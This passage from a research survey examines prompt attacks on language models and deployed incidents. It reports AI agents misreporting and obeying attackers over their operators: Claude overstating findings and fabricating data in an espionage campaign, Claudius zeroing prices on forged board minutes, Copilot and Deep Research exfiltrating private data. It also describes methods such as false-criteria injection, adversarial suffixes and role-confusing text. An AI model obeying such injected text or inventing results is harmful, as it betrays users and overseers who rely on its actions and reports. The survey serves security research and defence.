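Text that gives no instruction can also interfere with reasoning. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) introduces CatAttack, a method that adds irrelevant text to maths problems. An attacking model first searched for additions that would make DeepSeek V3 fail. It succeeded on 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had solved. DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, also failed on 114 of these altered problems.

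The researchers then checked R1's failures by hand and found that only 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals. In the rest, the attack had changed the question, as PAIR may have done in the jailbreak experiments. They therefore selected three sentences that can follow any problem without changing its meaning: advice about saving money, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer might be near a certain number.

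On 225 new problems, the reported error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% for R1. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, it reached 8.0%, which was 2.83 times the normal rate. These figures exaggerate the effect, because they count a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. Even if the sentences did nothing, a model that is wrong 1.5% of the time would have three chances to fail. If the errors were independent, it would fail at least once in 4.4% of cases:

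1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 0.044

The same calculation gives 8.2% for the smaller model. A model tends to repeat errors on the same hard problems, so chance probably contributed less than calculated, and the sentences may still have had some effect. The separate results for each sentence are a better guide to that effect. The three sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0, and the smaller model's by 1.94, 1.24 and 1.24. The 1.0 appears to be for the sentence about cats, although according to the paper's abstract this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. With error rates this low, each of these differences depends on a few problems.

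The sentences also made some answers longer. R1 used more than 1.5 times as many tokens as it had for the original problem in 28% of cases, and o1 did so in 26.4%. Rajeev and colleagues don't compare this with how much the length varies between two ordinary attempts at the same problem. To the extent that the effect is real, it is a loss of efficiency at the model's own task. It differs from OverThink because a fact about cats gives the model nothing extra to do.

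Besides distracting the model, the question about a number can influence which wrong answer it gives, which the sentence about cats can't do. In one example, R1 correctly calculated that a side of a triangle was 61 units long. When the prompt also asked whether the answer might be around 175, R1 ran into contradictions and settled on 175. Scoring both kinds of failure as "errors" hides this difference, but measuring how far the model's answer is from the true answer and from the attacker's, as Anwar and colleagues did, would reveal it.

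### The right task with false rules

An attacker can also leave the task alone and change the rules for doing it. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, asked models to detect spam, toxic comments and negative reviews, and added false criteria to the text being classified. A spam email might end with a notice that only emails with active links now count as spam. If the email has no links, a model that accepts this rule will not mark it as spam.

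For each message, the attack used a plausible criterion that the message didn't meet. The researchers measured the share of correct verdicts that the attack reversed. The table compares this attack with a direct command to give the wrong verdict, with and without a warning in the prompt about hidden instructions. The model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

| Percentage of correct verdicts reversed | Toxic comments | Negative reviews | Spam |
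|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command, no warning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Direct command, warning | 25.6 | 1.6 | 67.8 |
| False criteria, no warning | 93.7 | 93.9 | 96.1 |
| False criteria, warning | 94.2 | 94.4 | 96.1 |
| One part only: criteria without sample reasoning, no warning | 54.8 | 58.2 | 45.5 |

The warning often stopped the direct command but had no effect on the false criteria. Training a model to ignore instructions found in data helped more. Liu and colleagues tested two defences of this kind, StruQ and SecAlign. The false criteria still reversed 47% to 59% of verdicts under StruQ. Under SecAlign, they reversed 55% for spam but only 15% for toxic comments and 23% for negative reviews. A defence built against goal hijacking therefore offered considerable protection on two of the three tasks.

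To check that the models were still doing the user's task, the researchers added harmless extra instructions to the developer's prompt, such as a required output format. With the false criteria, Gemma followed three of the four instructions 98% of the time. It completed the fourth, a small extra task, 76% of the time, compared with 69% without any attack. Under direct commands, it followed each instruction less than half the time.

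Liu and colleagues require that the added text never directly command a verdict, but the full attack is less subtle than this suggests. It includes sample reasoning that applies the false rule and concludes that the message belongs in the wrong class. A model could copy this conclusion without adopting the rule. The version without the sample reasoning is a cleaner test of whether the model adopts the rule, and it still reversed about half of Gemma's verdicts, a large effect for a made-up rule in an untrusted email.

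Across the five models and three tasks, models were more vulnerable where their normal accuracy was higher, with a correlation of 0.62. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can do well on easy tasks by relying on simple cues, which an attacker can replace with others. This explanation is plausible, but 15 data points from three tasks can't establish it.

An attack that gives a model the attacker's rule for identifying spam can be classed as goal hijacking or capability breakdown, depending on how one describes the model's task. If the task is "classify this email as spam or not", the model has kept its aim and done badly, which looks like breakdown. But a developer who asks for spam detection also has a meaning of "spam" in mind, and a model that accurately applies the attacker's meaning instead is competently doing a different task. Goal hijacking seems the better classification where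 the model really has adopted the attacker's rule, because the attacker decides the outcome and the attack relies on the model's ability to follow rules.

The experiment doesn't show how often that happened. With only two possible verdicts, any error is the answer the attacker wanted, so a confused model and a controlled one would get the same score. An evaluator could tell them apart by giving the model one false rule and testing it on many emails, much as CoinRun's researchers moved the coin. If the rule is that only emails with links are spam, a model that has adopted it should let through spam without links and block honest emails with links. A confused model should make mistakes in both groups, but without following the rule.

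By the same test, any errors caused by the sentence about cats would count as a mild form of capability breakdown. The sentence supplies no rule and favours no particular answer, so the errors should be scattered.

### When a loop counts as a refusal

Jailbreak studies can count a breakdown as a safety success. Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, attacked LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills in its whole reply over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. They gave it harmful requests, either with some words swapped or with an adversarial suffix, and classified every output that wasn't harmful as a "refusal".

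When the researchers read the outputs, they found several kinds in this class. Some were real refusals. Others repeated the same text, made no sense or had nothing to do with the request. Still others were "skeletal" replies, which had the headings or numbered steps of a harmful answer but no content. Repetitive, nonsensical and unrelated outputs were much more common with the suffixes, which rarely succeeded.

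Neyroud and Corley don't give the number of outputs of each type, so the low success rate of the suffixes could mean that LLaDA recognised the requests and declined, or that the suffixes left it unable to answer anything. They favour the second explanation and describe the model as "confused". Their final comparison also used only 50 requests. They report a baseline refusal rate of 93.65% before any attack, but this was for a version of the model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so some of those refusals may have been failures to answer.

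Other studies make the opposite mistake and count nonsense as a successful jailbreak. This can happen when a program only searches for refusal phrases, and it helps explain the inflated scores that Souly and colleagues found.

| Invented figures, 100 attempts each | Attack C | Attack D |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 10 | 10 |
| Clear refusals | 85 | 20 |
| Loops or nonsense | 5 | 70 |
| Refusal rate if every harmless output counts as a refusal | 90% | 90% |
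| Success rate if every output without a refusal phrase counts as a success | 15% | 80% |

The model resisted both attacks equally well under the first method, while attack D counts as a very effective jailbreak under the second. Neither method shows that D disabled the model in 70 of 100 attempts.

The skeletal replies are the most misleading to count as refusals, because the model had started to comply with the attacker but failed to produce the content, as when the office assistant forwarded an empty document. With a better attack or a more capable model, the reply might include that content. Evaluators can report refusals, harmful answers, empty answers and incoherent output separately. They can also add the same suffix to harmless questions, as Souly and colleagues did with jailbreaks, to see whether the model produces nonsense there too.

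## What happens inside the model in each case

An assistant that follows an instruction to repeat itself can write the same text as one that has broken down, but the computations that produce the text may differ. Researchers can examine these computations in open models, whose weights are public.

### Layers, attention and the residual stream

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's list, whose running total researchers call the residual stream:

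new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

Attention consists of many heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and passes on a weighted average of what they contain. The weights add up to 1, so when some text gets more weight, the rest gets less. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's list of numbers to predict the next token.

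A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property of the text from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes that text. A probe can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Text that passes for the user's

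Chat software wraps each piece of text in tags that mark its role, such as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of roles by these tags. They wrapped the same passages from ordinary web pages in each type of tag and trained a probe to identify the tag from the residual stream. Since the words were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For any token, the probe gives a probability for each role. "Userness" is the probability that the text comes from the user, and "CoTness" is the probability that it is the model's own reasoning, or chain of thought.

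The probe also responded to style. In one conversation, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% when the researchers tagged everything as the user's. In tests of 200 real conversations on four models, users' messages still had a Userness of 76% to 88% after the researchers tagged them as tool output. Because of this role confusion, a command in a stranger's email can have much the same internal label as a request from the employee.

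Role confusion also predicted which attacks would succeed, before the model had written anything. In one experiment, the attacks combined harmful requests with text that imitated the model's reasoning. Rewording this text to remove the style but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10% and the average CoTness from 79% to 29%. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest. In another experiment, an agent read web pages that contained the same command to send out a private file, but with different text around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the command had the lowest Userness to 70% where it had the highest.

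These experiments varied the wording deliberately, so they show that it causes attacks to succeed. The evidence that wording works *through* role confusion is weaker. Rewording might also have made the argument less persuasive, but absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), which makes that explanation less likely. A direct test would lower a command's Userness inside the model without changing the text, but the main experiments changed only the text.

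If the explanation is right, a hijacked agent can remain skilful because the model processes the command correctly and misidentifies only who wrote it.

### Gates on untrusted text

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that gives each attention head learned gates, which scale its attention to trusted and untrusted text. The developer labels the text, so the model doesn't have to work out where it came from. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they trained only 18,432 gate values and left the rest of the model unchanged.

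Another model was then trained to rewrite injections until they worked. The strongest version of this attack succeeded 97% of the time against the original model, 85% against the same model with SecAlign, and 10% against the gated model. The gated model scored 67.2% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 68.3% for the original. Controlling attention therefore made the model much harder to hijack with little loss of ability. But the gates can also block useful instructions. On AgentDyn, where agents have to adapt to what they read, the gates cut a Llama model's success rate on harmless tasks from 33.7% to 18.3%.

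Shilov and colleagues applied the role probes to GPT-OSS-20B with and without the gates. With the gates, the probes identified tool output much more accurately, and injected commands had lower Userness. The researchers describe the link between better role perception and greater resistance as a correlation. Part of it could be an artefact, because they trained the probes for the gated model on tool text that had already passed through the gates. The probes may therefore have learned to detect the gates' effect on the numbers.

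Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend more. With only the minority's gates on, the model correctly flagged 28.2% of injections in a set of emails, compared with 11.0% with no gates and 3.1% with all the gates on. All three versions obeyed fewer than 1% of the injections, so a model can resist an injection without reporting it.

### Noticing an injection and following it

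Models in the browser tests often followed injections that they could recognise when asked, so noticing an attack and following it may show up differently inside a model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal signals on 2,000 attacks against each of two open models, Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (26 billion). The table shows how well three of the signals ranked attacks above harmless prompts. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

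| Internal signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moves away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Outside text resembles a system prompt | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Probe trained to detect injections | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The probe trained to detect injections did better on attacks that failed, perhaps because a blatant attack is easier both to detect and to refuse. The attention signal was best at identifying the attacks that worked, ahead of the role signal. But the role probe measured resemblance to a system prompt, not Userness, so this result isn't directly comparable with those of Ye and colleagues.

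All these results are correlations, and successful attacks may differ from failed ones in length or wording. For Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks were versions that the researchers had strengthened by adding text that presented the injected instruction as authoritative. The added text could have attracted attention by itself.

The attention signal comes from *Attention Tracker* (2024), which found that the same heads shifted their attention under attack across several sets of short prompts. The signal works much less well on agents. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tried it on 51 AgentDojo cases with five small models, and its average score was 0.57, close to chance. In one model, about 42% of the heads attended relatively more to the user's instruction when an injection was present. A classifier trained on AgentDojo cases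 and using every head scored 0.94, so the injections did affect attention, but in a different pattern. Kawasaki and Lee also tested whether an injection was present, not whether it succeeded. If many of the injections failed, we would expect a weak signal, given Gupta and Tembey's results.

### A suffix that dominates the last tokens before the answer

Adversarial suffixes work through attention too, even though they contain no readable command. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They optimised each suffix on one harmful request and tested it on 741. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The researchers call suffixes that work on many requests "universal".

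A few formatting tokens come between the user's message and the model's answer. When Ben-Tov and colleagues stopped these tokens from attending to the adversarial suffix, almost every jailbreak failed. Blocking the suffix's other routes only occasionally had this effect. The researchers also copied the attention output at the formatting tokens from successful jailbreaks into failed attempts at the same requests, which made most of them succeed. Both tests changed the model's internal values directly, so they are good evidence of cause and effect.

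To measure how much the suffix contributes, the researchers compared its part of the attention output, a_suffix, with the whole output, a, at the last formatting token:

dominance = (a_suffix · a) / (a · a)

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, while the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared. More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant, with a correlation of 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest.

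Weakening the strongest 1% of the connections between the user's text and the formatting tokens reduced the success rate from 60% to 9% on Gemma, 16% on a Qwen model and 24% on a Llama model. Scores on general tests fell by about two percentage points at most.

The suffix crowds out the request at the point where the answer begins, but the model can still use the request as it writes the rest. This may be why it can still give a relevant answer. It would also fit the small loss of accuracy that GCG caused in the Claude tests, if the suffix affected those models at all.

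### Where a loop begins

The most detailed internal evidence on capability breakdown concerns loops. In *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images and text. They made it loop with altered images and adversarial text, some of it produced by GCG, and kept only cases where the model repeated a cycle of one or two tokens at least ten times.

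At each layer, they measured how much the contribution R to the residual stream changed between one point in the loop and the same point a cycle later:

change = average of |R(t + q) − R(t)|

Here t is a token's position and q is the length of the cycle. For output with no dominant loop, they compared neighbouring tokens. They then looked for the layer where the change was smallest and steadiest. Counting from 0, this was always between layers 0 and 3 in loops, while in normal text it was between layers 9 and 18. They found the same pattern in a text-only model and a reasoning model.

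Identical tokens have nearly identical activations in the first layers, so a small early change might show only that the text repeats. To rule this out, the researchers had the model describe a picture in one sentence and then write a word exactly ten times. The requested repetition looked like normal text, so they concluded that the early signal was specific to uncontrolled loops.

The control is weaker than it looks. It had only five items, and the method detects a repeating unit only if it fills more than half of the output. In the two control outputs the paper prints, the repeated word fills about a third. If the same rule applied, the method was mostly comparing neighbouring words in an ordinary sentence, so a normal result would be expected. A better control would be a request whose correct answer is almost entirely one repeated word.

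The strongest evidence comes from changing values in the model's first layer. Zhang and colleagues used pairs of prompts that were identical except for a GCG suffix that caused a loop. They replaced selected first-layer values in the looping run with those from the normal run. They also tried the reverse, adding the difference between the two runs to the normal one.

| Change at the first layer | Runs that loop | Average length in tokens |
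|---|---|---|
| Attack, nothing changed | 100% | 4,096 |
| Attack, selected values restored | 20% | 828 |
| Attack, random values restored | 60% | 2,462 |
| Normal prompt, nothing changed | 0% | 11 |
| Normal prompt, attack difference added to selected values | 0% | 2 |
| Normal prompt, attack difference added to random values | 0% | 11 |

Restoring the selected values ended 80% of the loops, so these values help to sustain them. The reverse change made the model stop almost at once instead of looping, so the values aren't enough to start a loop. The loops also seem easy to disrupt, since restoring random values ended 40% of them. The rates are all multiples of 20%, which would fit a sample of only five pairs, and the gap between selected and random values would then be two loops. First-layer values still closely reflect the input text, so restoring them may partly have the same effect as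 deleting the suffix.

Permanently weakening the selected values works as a defence. Across three models that accept images, it cut the share of runs that looped by an average of 57 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only from 80.5% to 80.0%. The reduction averaged about 85 points for image attacks but only 40 for text attacks. On the Qwen model, the loop rate under one text attack fell only from 32% to 28%. Simply forbidding the model to repeat a phrase kept the rate at 4% or less in every test, so the internal method is more useful for studying loops than for stopping them.

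### Repetition neurons and attention sinks

Earlier work located repetition much deeper in the model. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, studied four models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters that had fallen into loops without any attack. They looked for MLP neurons that were more active in the 30 tokens after a loop began than in the 30 before. These neurons were most common in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle layers.

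Switching off these neurons reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching them on in normal texts produced loops, whereas the first-layer change of Zhang and colleagues did not. This may be because loops start in early layers and later neurons drive the copying. However, the two studies measured different things in different models. Activating random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so some loops may result from general disturbance rather than a dedicated mechanism.

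In one example, a model with its repetition neurons switched on finished its sentence and then copied text from before the intervention. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons make the model treat copying as its task. If so, a model stuck in a loop can be using an intact skill, copying, at the wrong time. It has still lost the ability to do what the user asked.

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated the opposite problem, the drift away from a repeated word that made ChatGPT leak training data. Their explanation involves attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a very large share of the model's attention. The first token is normally an attention sink, and this seems to help language models write fluently. The first token can attend only to itself, which is how the first layer of Llama 2 identifies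 it. One or two neurons in an early layer then greatly increase the values in that token's internal representation, which causes later layers to attend to it.

A long run of one word can resemble a first token inside the model because averaging many identical items gives the item itself. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the run grows, the model's representation of the last token approaches its representation of that token on its own. The neurons that respond to a first token then also respond to the repeated words, which receive abnormal attention.

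Switching off the neurons removed most of the abnormal increase in both the first token and the repeated ones. A patch that held one such neuron at its normal level stopped the drift in the researchers' examples and changed scores on standard tests by less than two percentage points. They did not measure how often the patch works, and some words never triggered the effect. The account doesn't explain why the text that follows sometimes comes from the training data.

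### Whether the two failures look different inside

Layer depth alone can't distinguish hijacking from breakdown, because signs of both appear in early and late layers. For hijacking, the dominance of universal suffixes was most informative in later layers, but Ye and colleagues found that style outweighed tags from the early layers onwards. Loops, a form of breakdown, were detectable in the first four layers, while repetition neurons are most common in the last layer.

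Unusual attention can't distinguish hijacking from breakdown either, since suffixes, successful injections and long runs of one word can all attract it. A suffix or an injected command contributes content that shapes the answer, while attention sinks normally contribute very little. That may be the difference, but nobody has compared the two directly. Loops may not need captured attention, because Zhang and colleagues found that attention output in the first two layers stayed within its normal range.

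The evidence on each side also varies in strength, and none of the experiments in the table looked inside a leading commercial model.

| Study | What changing the model's internals showed | What remains a correlation | Parameters, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Not tested in the main experiments | Role confusion and attack success | 20 to 120 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Gating attention reduces hijacking | Role perception and resistance | 20 and 70 (role probes: 20) |
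| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Jailbreaks depend on attention to the suffix | Dominance and universality | 1.5 to 8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Early values help to sustain loops | The location of the loop signal | 3 in the restoration test |
| Hiraoka and Inui | Certain neurons promote loops | The rise in their activity during loops | About 2 to 3 |
| Yona and colleagues | Certain neurons create attention sinks | Attention sinks and leaked training data | 7 to 8 |

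No published study appears to have applied the same probes to both kinds of attack. GCG makes such a study feasible because it can produce jailbreak suffixes and looping suffixes of equal length for the same model. Researchers could measure role confusion, dominance and the early loop signal for each type of suffix. They could then test whether weakening attention to the suffix also ends loops and whether restoring the early values also stops jailbreaks. If each remedy worked equally well on both failures, the two would probably share a mechanism.

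The study should also include a plain instruction, hidden in an email, to repeat a phrase. If the office assistant loops because it is obeying that instruction, the instruction should have high Userness, and switching the assistant's attention away from it should end the loop. The early loop signal would be informative only if it was absent when a user legitimately asked for the same long repetition.

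## Reported cases from deployed systems

Most people use commercial models, whose internals outsiders can't examine as they can with open models. When a commercial system fails in use, the evidence is usually an incident report, which tends to describe the damage in more detail than the model's behaviour. Few reports give figures for engagement, completion or the baseline without an attack.

### Data theft without a click

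EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, closely resembles the case of the hijacked office assistant. Copilot can search a company's emails and files. In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs showed that an outsider could send an employee an email that made Copilot pass private data back to the sender, without the employee clicking on anything. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections and sent the data out through a Microsoft service that Copilot had permission to contact.

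In the demonstration, Copilot's goal changed and it pursued the new one competently. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how Copilot found data beyond the hostile email and put it into a request that the attacker could read. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers. The case therefore shows that the attack could work, but not how reliably. Researchers who disclose a flaw publish the attack that worked and seldom count the attempts that the model ignored or that only made it ramble.

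In a similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, connected to a Gmail account, leaked data in 100% of repeated controlled tests. The agent sent the data from the servers it ran on, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. When a hijacked agent competently carries out the attacker's goal, the victim may therefore have nothing to report.

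### An unauthorised software release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025, its developers set up an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to sort the bug reports and requests that anyone could post on the project's GitHub page. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan reported that an attacker could use the title of such a post to make the agent run commands. He tested this on a copy of the project, and Claude complied in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made.

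Khan told Cline about the flaw on 1 January 2026, but the company acted only after he published it on 9 February. On 17 February someone used a stolen publishing token, a credential for issuing software in the company's name, to release an altered version of Cline. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that staff had tried to cancel this token eight days earlier but deleted the wrong one. The altered version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. This version was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to a blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

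The attacker's motive is unclear. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no malicious code in the release. The attack may have been a prank, a warning or a rehearsal for a more harmful one.

It is also uncertain whether the attacker hijacked the agent at all. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's release process around the start of February. He called the agent "the most obvious path" but wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. The blog post states as fact that the attacker got the token by injecting a prompt, while *Incident 1680* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built mainly from news articles, qualifies the claim with "reportedly". A log of what the agent read and did on the day of the theft could show whether it was hijacked.

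Even a confirmed hijacking would reveal little about how much ability the agent kept, because the agent only had to run one command, after which ordinary malicious software could carry out the rest of the attack. The early GPT-3 experiments also required little of the model, which only had to print one sentence.

The signs of tampering that Khan noticed were failed runs of Cline's nightly release software. They support David C's advice to treat failures as possible early signs of an attack, although here the failures were in conventional software, not the model.

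### Money sent on a chatbot's word

In May 2026 an X user took about 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to xAI's chatbot Grok. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Bankrbot, an automated trading service, made the transfer. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reported that, according to Bankr's founder, nobody at xAI administered the wallet and only Grok's X account controlled it. About 80% of the money was later returned.

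The attacker wanted money and got it, so the two systems together performed well enough to carry out the attack. But Grok's aim may not have changed. If the attacker asked Grok to decode the message and it did, Grok was doing a normal task for a user. The mistake would then be that Bankrbot treated Grok's public reply as an order from the wallet's owner. If Bankrbot's rules accepted any instruction from that account, it was also working as designed. An attacker can therefore hijack a combination of systems without changing the aim of either one.

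If instead the message persuaded Grok to order the transfer, this was an ordinary prompt injection. The exact wording of the attacker's post and Grok's reply would help decide between the two explanations. The public record is thin, since the AI Incident Database entry is based on two reports and an AI system wrote the OECD's summary.

### A spy's assistant that made things up

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest account of a hijacked model in deployment. In September 2025 the company detected what it identifies as a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems and collect intelligence. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

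The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. The operators changed the purpose of the work by lying about it, so this jailbreak counts as goal hijacking from Anthropic's point of view, but Claude may have gone on pursuing what it took to be a defensive aim.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a stolen database, while a human operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Yet Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

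The 80% to 90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much of that work was correct. The handful of intrusions among 30 targets isn't a completion rate either, because the targets' defences presumably differed and people chose when to proceed with an attack.

The fabrications could be a form of jailbreak tax, or Claude might make the same errors in any long hacking job. Anthropic calls them hallucinations but doesn't report Claude's error rate when authorized security testers give it the same tasks. Without that rate, the report is evidence that a deceived model was both useful and unreliable, but not that the deception made it unreliable.

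Anthropic noticed the campaign because the attack went on for so long. A group whose jailbreak left Claude unable to hack anything would probably have given up sooner and attracted less attention. Anthropic also sees only how its own models are used.

### The vending machine that gave everything away

In November 2025 Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius run a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal newsroom, with instructions to make a profit. Joanna Stern described the experiment in a Journal article, which To Vima republished. Claudius followed its rules while only a few people could message it. Once nearly 70 journalists had access, one used more than 140 messages to convince it that it was a Soviet machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero and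 was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

Anthropic then installed a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added a second agent as Claudius's boss. For a while Claudius refused to lower prices. Then a journalist produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the boss's powers and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the document and accepted it, and everything was free again.

The journalists wanted free goods and enjoyed the contest. Whether Claudius's goal changed depends on how one describes its job, as with the spam filter that accepted a false definition of spam. If its job was to make a profit, Claudius dropped that goal, adopted the goal of obeying the board, and carried out the board's supposed orders correctly. If its job was to run the business properly, Claudius was still trying to do that but was bad at recognising a forgery. That would be a failure of capability,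 though the attack may not have caused it, since Claudius may never have been good at spotting forgeries.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that Claudius's context window may have filled up and that it lost track of its goals, which would be closer to capability breakdown. They could test this by giving the agent an equally long history of honest conversations. If it still abandoned its prices, length would be the cause. In the newsroom, long conversations and manipulation occurred together, so the story doesn't show their separate effects.

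One error looks more like breakdown. Claudius told an employee that it had left cash for her beside the machine, which it could not do, and she went to look for it. No journalist is reported to have asked Claudius to say this.

The experiment is weak evidence of how often customers' agents fail this way, because Anthropic had invited the journalists to test the agent and the model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude.

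### Nonsense without an attacker

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT started giving users nonsense. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes a reply that included the phrase "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type". A user quoted by Gizmodo noticed that replies began normally and then deteriorated.

OpenAI (2024) traced the nonsense to an update that introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses its next token, so no attacker was involved. On some processor configurations, the software produced incorrect results, which led the model to pick slightly wrong tokens. OpenAI marked the problem as resolved about 16.5 hours after its first public notice.

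ChatGPT's output resembled what Llama 2 produced when Geiping and colleagues attacked it. One user wondered in public whether he had broken ChatGPT, although he had been using it as usual.

An operator can often tell a software fault from an attack by looking beyond a single conversation. A fault should affect many unrelated users making ordinary requests at about the same time, and should disappear once engineers undo the update that caused it. A hostile prompt should affect only the conversations that contain it, and should usually work again when someone repeats it on a healthy system.

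### How failures enter the record

OpenAI reported the ChatGPT fault on its service status page, under the title *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024). EchoLeak is listed in a public register of security flaws, Cline issued a security advisory, and Anthropic wrote a report on the espionage campaign. Hijackings and breakdowns therefore tend to appear in different records, and a hostile prompt that only made a chatbot ramble might not appear in any of them.

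Many failures appear only in companies' internal records. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, found hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI in Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. In a sample of severe cases, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% failed deployments and 14.5% "invalid inference", which users often had to report themselves. These labels describe symptoms, so a prompt attack could fall into the same category as a software bug if both made a model ramble.

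People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of those in other cloud services. Many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. A monitor that tracks failed requests can easily miss a reply that arrives on time but makes no sense.

By contrast, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents in 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft's total includes many minor faults, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing, but they show how strongly the count depends on the record used.

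Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The people who run the database then have to pick up the report and judge it relevant. A breakdown caused by a hostile prompt is likely to drop out at the second filter, because it looks like a bug. A hijacking used to steal data quietly may drop out at the first. Both kinds of failure are therefore undercounted, and nobody knows which is undercounted more.

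News coverage adds its own bias. The AI Incident Database relies on it heavily, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that the media favour surprising or controversial events. A newsroom tricking a vending machine into buying a live fish is more newsworthy than a chatbot repeating itself. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that such databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Every case in this section involves a product or model from a large American company. Three involve Claude, but Anthropic published one of these itself and set up another, so this doesn't show that Claude is easier to attack.

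*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that databases also tend to define an incident as a single event. An attack that made a model reason for longer than necessary in thousands of conversations might cost its operator a lot of money without producing such an event.

A database summary can leave out what caused a failure. The AI Incident Database's summary of the vending-machine case (*Incident 1313*) lists zero prices, inappropriate purchases and a failure to "maintain profit controls", but not the fake rule or the forged minutes. A researcher who sorted incidents by their summaries would probably class this one as a malfunction.

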